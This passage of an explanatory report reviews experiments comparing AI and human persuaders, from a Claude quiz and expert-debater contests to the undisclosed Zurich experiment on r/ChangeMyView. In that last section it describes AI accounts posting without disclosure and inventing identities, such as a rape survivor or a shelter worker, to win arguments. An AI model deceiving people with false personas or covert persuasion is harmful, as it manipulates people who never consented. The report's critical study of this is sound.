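Claude was about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders on the first question and lost about a point on each question after that, so its lead was about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders' success rate stayed the same. Nearly all of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it became warier, and took its side 60.5 per cent of the time afterwards, down from 72.6 per cent before. People who had the same experience with a human persuader did not become warier.

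This may be because Claude was easy to spot. Of its partners, 91 per cent correctly guessed that they were talking to an AI, while people with a human partner did no better than chance. But people who wrongly took their human partner for an AI were no harder to persuade than those who guessed correctly, so Claude's style, rather than the belief that it was an AI, may have put people off. Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count repeated phrases and arguments, and it found more in Claude's chats than in the humans'. The team did not plan these analyses in advance. Still, Claude did best with complete strangers and lost more than half of its lead within half an hour, so it may not do so well in longer relationships.

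#### Sounding certain

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the human persuaders wrote 14. Claude also used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally". Liu and colleagues suggest that people take such confidence as a sign of knowledge.

To test this, they estimated how much more often Claude used these words than humans did, and multiplied that by how much more often people complied with persuaders who used them. When they considered five features of the text together, only maximizers made a contribution clearly above zero, accounting for 1.4 points of the 7.9-point lead. The amount of text accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but the margin of error included zero. The study did not randomly vary the wording, so confident words may just accompany some other feature that persuades people.

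A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gives another reason for doubt. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but persuaded people less. On the question types used in both experiments, quiz takers sided with DeepSeek 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent for the human persuaders, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was clearly ahead only when it argued for wrong answers. The follow-up reused the first experiment's results for human persuaders instead of recruiting new ones, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised contest.

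### An average that finds no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, covering 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. It measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. In the quiz, for example, Claude's overall lead of 7.6 points divided by a standard deviation of about 20 gives roughly 0.38. The average over all 12 comparisons was 0.02 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09, p = .53), which is almost no difference.

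Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, had also found parity, in 121 experiments on AI agents of many kinds, including virtual assistants and robot journalists. But an average is only as informative as the studies that go into it, and these were very different from one another:

| Model | Format | Topic | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | One message | Health | 2 |
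| GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | One message | Politics | 2 |
| GPT-3 | One message | Propaganda | 1 |
| GPT-4 | One message | Health | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | Politics | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | Quiz | 1 |

Seven of the 12 comparisons tested a single written message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025. Some studies measured changes in opinion, and others only asked readers how effective a message seemed. The two GPT-4 conversation rows are the debates, and the last row is the quiz.

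Averaging a mixture like this can hide a recent lead. In an invented example, if all seven one-message comparisons came out at −0.10 and all five conversations at +0.19, the average would be 0.02, which describes neither group. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raises the similar possibility that larger models have persuasive abilities that a 200-word message can't bring out.

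The real data support this explanation only weakly. About three-quarters of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the average started slightly in favour of humans and rose to about zero. But when they tested the model, format and topic one at a time, none made a statistically significant difference.

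Together, the three factors explained 82 per cent of the variation between studies. In this combined analysis, conversations did better than single messages by 0.49, a large gap, and models did better on health than on politics. But the analysis uses six adjustable numbers to describe the seven kinds of study in the table, so it would fit well almost whatever the results had been. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Its most favourable prediction is for conversations with GPT-3 about health, which none of the studies tested. Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn about overfitting. It's plausible that success depends on the model, the format and the topic, but 12 comparisons can't show how much each one matters, so the case for a recent lead has to rest on the individual contests.

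### Who the humans were

Salvi's debaters came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They earned €2.50 for about 15 minutes, however well they argued. They learned their topic a minute before the debate, often had never thought much about it, and might have to defend a view they didn't hold. The researchers excluded 20 debates because a human participant appeared to have used a chatbot or copied text, and another 13 because someone had written nonsense, next to nothing or an incomplete answer.

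The quiz persuaders had more reason to try, but only about one in seven could win the £10 prize, so it was worth about £1.40 to the average persuader. Their 14 words per question don't suggest great effort. Liu and colleagues accurately call these humans "incentivized", but a salesperson who lives on commission has a much stronger incentive.

Headlines that AI matches or beats humans at persuasion are often based on contests against people with no particular talent for it, who type under a time limit about something they don't care about. These contests show that a model can do better than the average person under those conditions, but not how it compares with someone who has prepared, believes in the cause, or already knows the listener.

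Even this weak comparison group provides some evidence about learning from text. Online workers have a lifetime of practice talking to people, while the models had no known training on whether they had changed anyone's mind. Neither team appears to have tested several prompts and kept the most persuasive one. Salvi and colleagues describe their prompt as extremely simple, and Liu and colleagues ran a 35-person pilot only to test the software and plan the sample size. If ordinary social experience were essential for persuading strangers in writing, the workers should have won easily.

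A sceptic can reply that ordinary experience is poor preparation for these tasks, since few people practise defending a randomly chosen opinion to an anonymous stranger in four minutes. The skills people do learn from practice, like noticing a doubtful look or knowing when to drop a subject, were of little use in typed exchanges. Testing the sceptic's claim about what practice adds requires people who have practised persuasion itself, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues recruited professional canvassers and champion debaters.

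## Contests against champion debaters and professional canvassers

In 2012, IBM began work on a machine that could hold a live debate with a human champion. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, Project Debater. One component searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence about the motion. Another drew on a library of general arguments, quotations and analogies that people had written or edited by hand. To rebut an opponent, the system listed claims the opponent might make, converted the opponent's speech to text, checked which claims had come up, and read out replies matched to them.

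In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. Support for its side fell from 79 to 62 per cent of the audience, while support for his rose from 13 to 30. Most of the audience nevertheless said they had learned more from the machine.

One debate is weak evidence, and few people in the audience were left for the machine to persuade. In a broader test, paid raters read opening speeches on 78 motions without knowing where they came from. Project Debater's speeches scored higher than those of every other automatic system, including GPT-2, an early language model, but lower than those of expert debaters. Slonim and colleagues concluded that humans were still better at debating. They reasoned that debates often have no clear winner, so a machine can't learn by trial and error as a chess program does, and that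 there are too few records of debates to learn from. They also assumed that no single model could handle every part of a debate.

A few years later, a single model matched experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose model from Meta, face 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Five raters judged each debate without knowing which side was the model. The model won 51.2 per cent of the 500 verdicts and came sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. The margin of error is at least 4 points either way, so this is a tie. The raters scored the model higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

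### Finding better humans

Belluzzo's raters were spectators, who may judge a performance without being its target. In the experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, persuaders talked directly to the people they were trying to persuade. The researchers also sought out skilled human persuaders and gave them incentives to win. The 6,923 listeners took part in 18,978 conversations, each with one of 295 human persuaders, a commercial chatbot trying to persuade them, or a chatbot making neutral conversation.

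Three of the four experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, legalise assisted dying or raise the pension age. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The persuading chatbots came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The human persuaders fell into five classes:

- **Random laypeople** were ordinary online workers, as in the earlier contests.
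- **Selected laypeople** came through a three-week tournament in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations over four rounds. The researchers invited the top tenth to the main experiment.
- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions.
- **Coached debaters** were 43 of the same debaters, who came back for a second experiment after extra training.
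- **Professional canvassers** worked for a British fundraising firm. Their median career total was about 10,000 conversations.

The effects in this table are in points on the 100-point opinion scale.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
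| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid preparation, 25 practice conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the AI was clearly ahead of every class. The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the second experiment only, while the other rows use the AI's average over all three experiments.

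The best persuaders in each class could win up to £1,000, except among the random laypeople, who could win only £10. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged £8 to £10 and rose with their effectiveness relative to the AI. The debaters also voted on which issues everyone would argue about, and they picked the ones they expected to argue best.

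The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among listeners who started out opposed, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move. The lead was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions and 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each person in the first two experiments, since averages can hide a few exceptional individuals. None of the 318 estimates reached the AI's 13.9 points, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. This is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because most estimates rest on 10 to 25 conversations, so the statistical method pulls each one towards its group's average to reduce the influence of luck. This would also lower the estimate for an exceptionally persuasive person. Without the adjustment, three people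 outperformed the AI by more than the usual threshold for chance, but about 16 would have done so by luck if all 318 had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

### What practice did for the humans

The canvassers, who were paid £140 an hour, were about as persuasive as laypeople selected as the best tenth of a large group. The canvassers were 2.2 points more persuasive than random online workers, and the selected laypeople were 2.5 points more persuasive. The canvassers had held thousands of conversations in which they could see whether a passer-by donated, while the laypeople had held about 13 and been told only whether they had reached the next round of the tournament. The canvassers' experience may have helped them, but if practising on people is the way to learn persuasion, they should have done best.

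A canvasser could reasonably object that the experiment tested the wrong skills. Canvassers learn to stop strangers, read their faces and ask for money, but here they had to type arguments about the pension age. The later contest over donations was closer to their job.

The debaters' coaching is a more direct test of practice, because it supplied the feedback that had been missing. Their first practice conversations were with real listeners, but nobody told them how persuasive they had been. For the second experiment, they spent two four-hour sessions with a software tool that let them:

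- argue with the AI that had beaten them, and read its instructions
- look through their own earlier conversations, each marked with how far the listener had moved
- stop at any point in any of them and see what the AI would have written instead.

The debaters changed their style, writing about 19 per cent more words per message and making 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a margin of error from −0.5 to +2.5, so the improvement could be due to chance.

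That doesn't show that feedback is useless for learning persuasion, because the debaters and canvassers had so little of it. Suppose that listeners' opinions move up or down by about 15 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader's tactics. If a debater compares ten conversations that she opened with a story with ten that she opened with a statistic, luck alone could easily make the averages differ by 6 or 7 points. If one opening were really 2 points better than the other, she would need nearly 900 conversations with each to have a good chance of noticing. Even attentive people can hardly ever learn such things from experience. A canvasser has enough conversations over a career, but doesn't vary tactics at random or find out what people believe afterwards.

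Small lessons in persuasion take thousands of trials to find, which favours those who can run experiments on that scale, such as universities, campaigns and AI companies. It is therefore less surprising that people with years of practice did not have an overwhelming advantage over a model that, as far as we know, had not practised at all.

### Slowing the AI down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second. Debaters in the first experiment averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The researchers therefore added an AI to the second experiment that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, about 51 words and 92 seconds a message.

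The delay was easy to add, but the models obeyed the word limit only loosely, some writing too much and some too little. So the researchers corrected the average instead of policing each message. Let Ē be the average length they wanted, *p* the share of the planned messages already collected, and M̄ the model's average so far. The next day's instruction asked for messages of length

ℓ = (Ē − *p*M̄) / (1 − *p*).

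If the goal is 50 words and a model averages 60 over the first half of the experiment, the formula gives (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40 words for the second half, which brings the overall average to 50.

The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with a gap of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points ahead of its slowed version. Length and delay changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

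The AI's advantage over humans can be explained by its faster typing alone, without any special gift for persuasion. Even when it wrote no more than a human could, the general-purpose chatbot was as persuasive as debating champions who had spent 16 paid hours preparing, on issues the champions had chosen.

### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think more text persuades more because it contains more facts. Their software extracted every checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and looked it up on the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. On that scale each doubling counts equally, so the first ten claims count for more than the fourth ten.

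Human persuaders and the unrestricted chatbots did not differ detectably in persuasiveness once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims they made. The listeners' ratings are consistent with this. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human.

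The same research group's 2025 experiments had already suggested this account. Hackenburg and colleagues compared instructions that produced different numbers of claims and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 should have reduced its persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by 4.2, which fits diminishing returns.

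However, the evidence that the number of claims causes persuasion is weaker than the evidence for speed and length, because nobody assigned claim counts at random. A persuader who writes 300 words can also answer more of the listener's objections, give more examples and explain each one better, and all of these would increase with the number of claims. The 89 per cent describes the averages of a handful of groups, which vary less than individual conversations.

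The debaters also fit the theory poorly. They made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, so they must have gone from about three claims to between four and five. They were then as persuasive as a slowed AI that made about 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they were doing something else that worked. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their analysis, humans came out 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI with the same claim count, although that result just missed the usual threshold for significance.

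Another complication is that, in the experiments on conspiracy theories, telling the model to be brief cut the number of claims by a third without weakening its effect. Perhaps a few facts are enough there because a believer has usually named one or two pieces of evidence, and the model only has to answer those. An opinion on immigration or the monarchy rests on many considerations, and each new fact may shift it slightly.

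### Fast recall or social skill?

Someone who thinks the AI won by recalling facts quickly, with little sense of its audience, can point out that slowing it down mostly reduced the information it gave. They can also point to the 2025 experiments, where instructing the model to hear out the listener first worked less well than asking it to be as persuasive as possible. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that language models were excellent debaters, but that when they judged debates, their verdicts agreed with people's about as often as expected by chance. It concludes that the models write persuasive text without understanding the dialogue.

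The opposite case starts from the fact that recall alone has failed before. Project Debater had hundreds of millions of articles to draw on, and its audience learned more from it than from Natarajan, but he moved them further. Choosing which facts to use, putting them in an order that a stranger can follow, and connecting them to what the stranger has just said are skills too. Debaters train for years to acquire them. It is also hard to see a model's failure to predict judges' verdicts as proof that it lacks these skills, since a good speaker may be a poor judge of other people's speeches. (It would matter a great deal if anyone wanted models to practise on each other, because a listener who can't tell a convincing argument from a weak one gives useless feedback.)

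The evidence supports recall as the explanation for the AI's lead over humans, but its overall persuasiveness also reflects skill at argument. Without the extra volume, the lead disappears, but the AI remains about as persuasive as the best humans in the study. A system with no skill at argument wouldn't tie with champion debaters in messages of about 51 words, even if it knew more facts. These conversations hardly tested whether that skill extends to reading people, because listeners had already stated an opinion on a named policy and were waiting for an argument about it.

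### Asking for money

The fourth experiment asked listeners for money, because changing an opinion on a slider costs nothing. Each listener talked to a persuader and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments.

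Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 points (pence out of the pound), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. The first version of the paper reported gains of 17.2 and 6.4 points, and the canvassers' gain was barely statistically significant. In both versions, the AI's effect was around three times that of the professionals, who knew the cause well.

The donation result is harder to explain with the theory of claims. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that people who learned more from a conversation changed their attitudes more, but were no more likely to sign a petition. If information does little to make people act, either the AI did better than the canvassers for some other reason, or information works differently when people are asked for money.

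Listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of prompting a donation that the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion, helping people plan what to do, and building from small commitments to larger ones. The AI's instructions mentioned only one of the seven, explaining what a donation would achieve. Listeners also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings are the study's best evidence of social skill, but people who have just enjoyed a conversation tend to rate everything about it highly, which could explain why the AI led on all 14 questions.

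### Months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the listeners to answer again. The median follow-up came ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the canvassers' opinion experiment. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Listeners from the donation experiment received another £1 and could donate from it again, but the conversation no longer had a detectable effect on their giving.

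The researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance. Some decay was to be expected, since between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month in their 2025 experiments. But a loss of about 85 per cent is still much larger than in the conspiracy dialogues, whose effect showed no significant decline after two months. One possible explanation is that people who stop believing the moon landings were faked may seldom meet a new argument for it, while people who follow British politics will soon hear the other side on immigration. No experiment has compared the two under the same conditions, so this is a guess.

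An effect that fades can still be very useful to a persuader, for instance in the last week of an election campaign. But "more persuasive than experts" here means only that the AI was better at moving opinions over a quarter of an hour. It did not change most listeners' minds lastingly.

### What the chat window left out

When Hackenburg and colleagues revised the paper, they narrowed its title from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The qualification matters because some features of the chat window favoured the AI.

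To keep the human persuaders from using chatbots, the researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone. The humans also couldn't type while waiting for a reply, so they had to write each message from scratch while the listener waited. These rules kept the comparison clean, but they also prevented debaters with 16 hours of preparation from using prepared paragraphs. A campaign volunteer who answers voters by text message can paste in good answers from a file. Since the AI's lead depended on its output, limiting human output probably made the lead larger than it would be in such a campaign.

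In a spoken contest, debaters could also get through more than four times as many words in the same time, since they typed about 34 words a minute and people commonly speak at around 150. The AI would gain nothing, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud, however quickly the model composes it. If the AI leads because it produces more words, speech should shrink that lead considerably. Human persuaders may also have an advantage when listeners can hear a voice and perhaps see a face, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that other studies found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages, and none from adding attentive listening to video conversations.

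All the persuaders were strangers to their listeners. A doctor messaging a patient, or someone messaging a friend about an election, starts with trust that no chatbot in these experiments had, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage may not extend to such persuaders. The listeners were also paid to stay, and without a fee it would be hard to persuade a member of the public to spend 14 minutes reading an argument about the state pension.

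### Instructions that came from earlier trials

The AI was prepared too, because its instructions came from earlier trials on thousands of people. In the opinion contests, it was told to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. In the donation contest, it was told to explain what each donation would achieve.

A prompt like this records what the researchers, rather than the model, learned through trial and error, much like a page of advice that an experienced salesperson might give a newcomer.

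About half of the AI's lead over the elite debaters may have come from that page, and so from the trials. In 2025, models told to use facts moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. If the same 2.3-point difference held in 2026, then without the page the AI would have beaten the debaters by about 2.3 points instead of 4.6, and the random laypeople by about 6 instead of 8.2. If the difference grew in proportion to the newer models' larger effects, it would be about 2.7 points, leaving a lead of 1.9 over the debaters. These estimates are rough, because newer models may choose a good approach without being told, and nobody ran the 2026 contests with the plain instruction.

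This gives sceptics a strong argument. The models had read more about persuasion than any human ever will, yet when told simply to persuade, they didn't settle on the approach that worked best. Researchers had to experiment on people to identify it, as sceptics had said they would. A guess might also have been wrong for the other task, because in the petition experiments the instruction to supply facts about the issue was the least effective of eight.

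But the instruction only selected something the model could already do. It didn't teach the model any facts, or how to fit them to a listener's objection. All eight approaches in the petition experiments worked, and the best and worst were only 7.5 points apart. The coached debaters could read the AI's instructions and still gained only about a point. The instruction helped the model more, by 2.3 points, because the model can supply 37 claims in a conversation and a person can type only four or five.

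The researchers published 24 example conversations from these trials and withheld the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks and funded the work. The reasons are privacy and the risk that conversations labeled with how much they persuaded the listener could be used to train models to persuade.

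## The undisclosed persuasion experiment on Reddit

Almost all the listeners in the earlier experiments had agreed to take part in a study, and most were paid. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich tested language models on people who had not consented. The team's accounts posted more than a thousand arguments on a Reddit debating forum without telling anyone there that AI had written them. The results look very strong, but the forum's moderators, Reddit and many researchers condemned the way the team obtained them.

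### A forum that counts changed minds

On r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members, users post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge at least one aspect of the opinion, but replies further down the thread may agree with it. Posters whose view has changed reply to the comment responsible with a delta, named after the mathematical symbol for change. An automated account called DeltaBot records who received it (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026, *I understand your perspective*).

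A poster can award a delta without switching sides. The Zurich team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, illustrates the forum with a post arguing that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. One commenter objected that unequal pay would breed resentment among colleagues, and the poster gave a delta for "factors that I previously ignored". Another commenter earned a delta only with a second reply, which suggested higher pay for all teachers. A delta is all or nothing and depends on one person's judgement, so it probably misses smaller shifts, a limitation that *Change My View?* (2026), an analysis of older threads, also acknowledges. Nor does it show whether a change of view lasts, because nobody asks the poster again later.

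Most comments earn no delta. Posts from 2013 to 2015 drew about 50 comments on average, according to *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments. In a similar dataset analysed in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026), 91.3 per cent of users had never received a delta.

### How the system wrote its replies

The researchers, who have not published their names, describe a largely automated process:

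1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, checked whether someone could answer a new post using only knowledge from before 2024. The system skipped the rest, because the oldest of its models had learned nothing later than December 2023.
2. A program randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and reading difficulty. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a profile of the poster. In the "community aligned" condition, a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on delta-winning comments wrote the reply.
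3. For the personalised condition, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Its instructions, which 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces, suggested clues such as regional slang, mentions of a first job, and the forums the person visited.
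4. The system produced 16 drafts. In the generic and personalised conditions, they came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.
5. A language model acting as judge compared the drafts in pairs in a knockout tournament. Sixteen drafts became eight, then four, then two, and the winner of the last pair went forward.
6. A researcher checked the comment for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay. The delays centred on 15 minutes and ranged from 10 minutes to three hours.

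The draft describes no step that fed deltas back to the models, so the replies did not serve as practice. The fine-tuned model learned from records of other people's successes. The tournament could improve the replies in every condition only if the judge could recognise what would persuade a particular poster. Chen and colleagues found that models agree only slightly with real Reddit posters about what is persuasive, so the tournament may have added little. The Zurich team reported no results without the tournament.

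### What the deltas showed

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478, or about 160 per condition if the conditions were the same size. They compared the results with human users' direct replies to posts, counting a reply as successful if it led to a delta anywhere in the discussion below it.

| Source of the reply | Won a delta (%) | Margin of error (%) | Rank among regular users (percentile) | Rank among experts (percentile) |
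|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8 | 12 to 23 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Personalised | 18.0 | 13 to 25 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Fine-tuned on delta-winning comments | 9.0 | 5 to 14 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human users | 2.7 | 2 to 3 | – | – |

The profiles made no detectable difference. Each condition had about 160 posts. Personalised and generic replies differed by about two deltas, and the margin of error on that difference is about 8 percentage points either way. This agrees with the corrected results of Salvi's debates and with the small average effect of personal information in Hackenburg's experiments. Guessing strangers' ethnicity and politics from their old comments, the most intrusive part of the study, therefore made the replies little or no more persuasive.

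The model that had copied past successes won about half as many deltas as either of the other two, though the researchers describe it as trailing "slightly behind". Assuming again 160 posts each, it trailed the generic condition by about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the gap is probably real but could be very small.

### Why copying winners might have hurt

The comparison is confounded because the fine-tuned condition used only one model. In the other conditions, the judge could choose among drafts by three different models, which probably varied more than drafts by a single model.

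The model was also fine-tuned only on successful comments, with no failures to compare them with. This is a strange way to learn what makes a comment succeed, because most features common to successful comments also appear in unsuccessful ones, including the length, the tone, the in-jokes and the habit of quoting the post back at its writer. A model that imitates all this learns chiefly to sound like a user of r/ChangeMyView, and the average user's direct reply fails 97 times out of 100. The team chose this training to match the forum's style and unwritten norms. Many winning comments also come late in an exchange, like the suggestion about paying all teachers more, and may make poor opening replies.

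General chat training may produce a more persuasive style. Dönmez and Falenska had GPT-3.5 and two small open models reply to old posts from the forum, then asked crowdworkers to compare the replies with human comments that had won deltas. In 83 per cent of cases, the crowdworkers thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's view. Nearly all the models' replies signalled trust in the poster, with phrases like "I understand your perspective", which the delta-winning humans rarely did. The crowdworkers were not the posters and may have misjudged what would persuade them. But if posters have similar tastes, training a model to write like the human winners would make it less persuasive.

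The models with no special training beat the one fine-tuned on comments that had succeeded in the community, which is some evidence that general text and chat training teach persuasion well. But it isn't evidence against practice, because the fine-tuned model got no feedback on whether its own comments worked. Controlled experiments that train models on conversations with measured effects give better evidence of what such data can add.

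### Three to six times better than whom?

Dividing each rate by the human rate of 2.7 per cent gives 3.3 for the fine-tuned model, 6.2 for the generic condition and 6.7 for the personalised one, so the press repeated that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Random assignment makes the three conditions comparable with one another, but not with the human users, who chose which posts to answer. Human users could also reply to posts about recent news, which the filter kept from the bots, and could post short, careless replies.

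In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments, which the forum's moderators had released with Reddit's permission. The median length was 226 words, and each comment was chosen as the best of 16 drafts. The bots made a serious attempt every time, and a writer who does that will easily beat an average that includes thousands of people who don't.

The researchers tried to answer this objection by looking at individual users. Among people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, they counted as experts those who had also won at least 30 deltas before that year. The generic condition had a higher success rate than 96.5 per cent of these experts. Luck in the small samples can't explain this, because it spreads out the human rates and makes a high rank harder to reach. But an expert who writes five quick objections for every careful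 argument will have a modest success rate per comment, however persuasive the careful arguments are. The draft also says that the personalised condition was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI, which is far more than a count of deltas on a debating forum can support.

Speed could have helped the bots too, since they usually replied while the poster was still reading. The researchers report that their results held when they controlled for the time between post and comment, and were consistent across topics and reading levels. These checks are sensible, but the draft describes each in only part of a sentence and gives no figures for them.

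A bigger worry is that more than half of the posts were deleted after the bots had replied, for reasons that may be related to the outcome. People who were tired of arguing may have been more likely to delete their posts than people who had enjoyed a good answer. The researchers did not explain whether they also removed deleted posts from the human figures. The three rates imply roughly 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the overall rate would be about 6.6 per cent of 1,061 posts, or 2.4 times the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7 per cent. Those totals may follow different counting rules, but they also suggest that the bots' advantage was smaller than the headline figure, though still large.

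The experiment measured how well a model writes one reply to a stated opinion. The 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so the bots rarely returned to answer an objection. Human users could, and the researchers credited them with deltas they won later in the discussion. In Costello and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.2, a single tailored message achieved most of the effect of a full dialogue. This suggests that writing a single reply may be the larger part of written persuasion, at least where people have already explained their reasons.

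It will be hard to settle any of this. The draft was an extended abstract, written while the experiment was still running, and was never peer reviewed. The team has since promised not to publish its results and has permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Other researchers have the released comments, but not labels showing which model or condition produced them.

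### Invented lives

Some of the bots' success may have come from their false identities. One account posted as a male survivor of statutory rape, with details about his age and the woman who had targeted him. Another began a comment on racism "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* printed these comments. The Decoder found accounts posing as a former surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans.

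Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label all 1,532 released comments and found first-person claims to a social, professional or personal identity in 42.9 per cent. They checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and saw no systematic errors. The personalised condition covered only about a third of the posts, so if the released comments are typical, it can't account for all of these claims, and the generic or fine-tuned models must have invented biographies too.

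Almost all the comments also appealed to authority. About three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, and nearly two-thirds relied on supposed personal experience. In earlier samples of human arguments from the forum, most comments made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare human and AI comments in the same threads, so some of the difference could come from the topics.

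Personal testimony persuades partly because readers assume the speaker lived through the events described. Human users could also have lied, but most of those competing with the bots presumably drew only on their real lives. Without the labels, nobody can work out how many deltas the false biographies earned. A system limited to arguments and true statements might have earned nearly as many, or far fewer.

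The researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. The comments that passed this review included one in which the model posed as a rape survivor and, according to The Decoder, one arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

They also reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI was writing the comments, and took this as a sign that networks of such bots could blend into online communities. But Reddit had already removed many of the accounts for breaking its terms of service. Jaidka and Ahmed count 34 accounts, of which only 13 were still active when the moderators published their list. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, saying that the company had detected "many of these fake accounts". Reddit's systems may have reacted to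 how the accounts behaved rather than to their prose.

### Consent and the complaint

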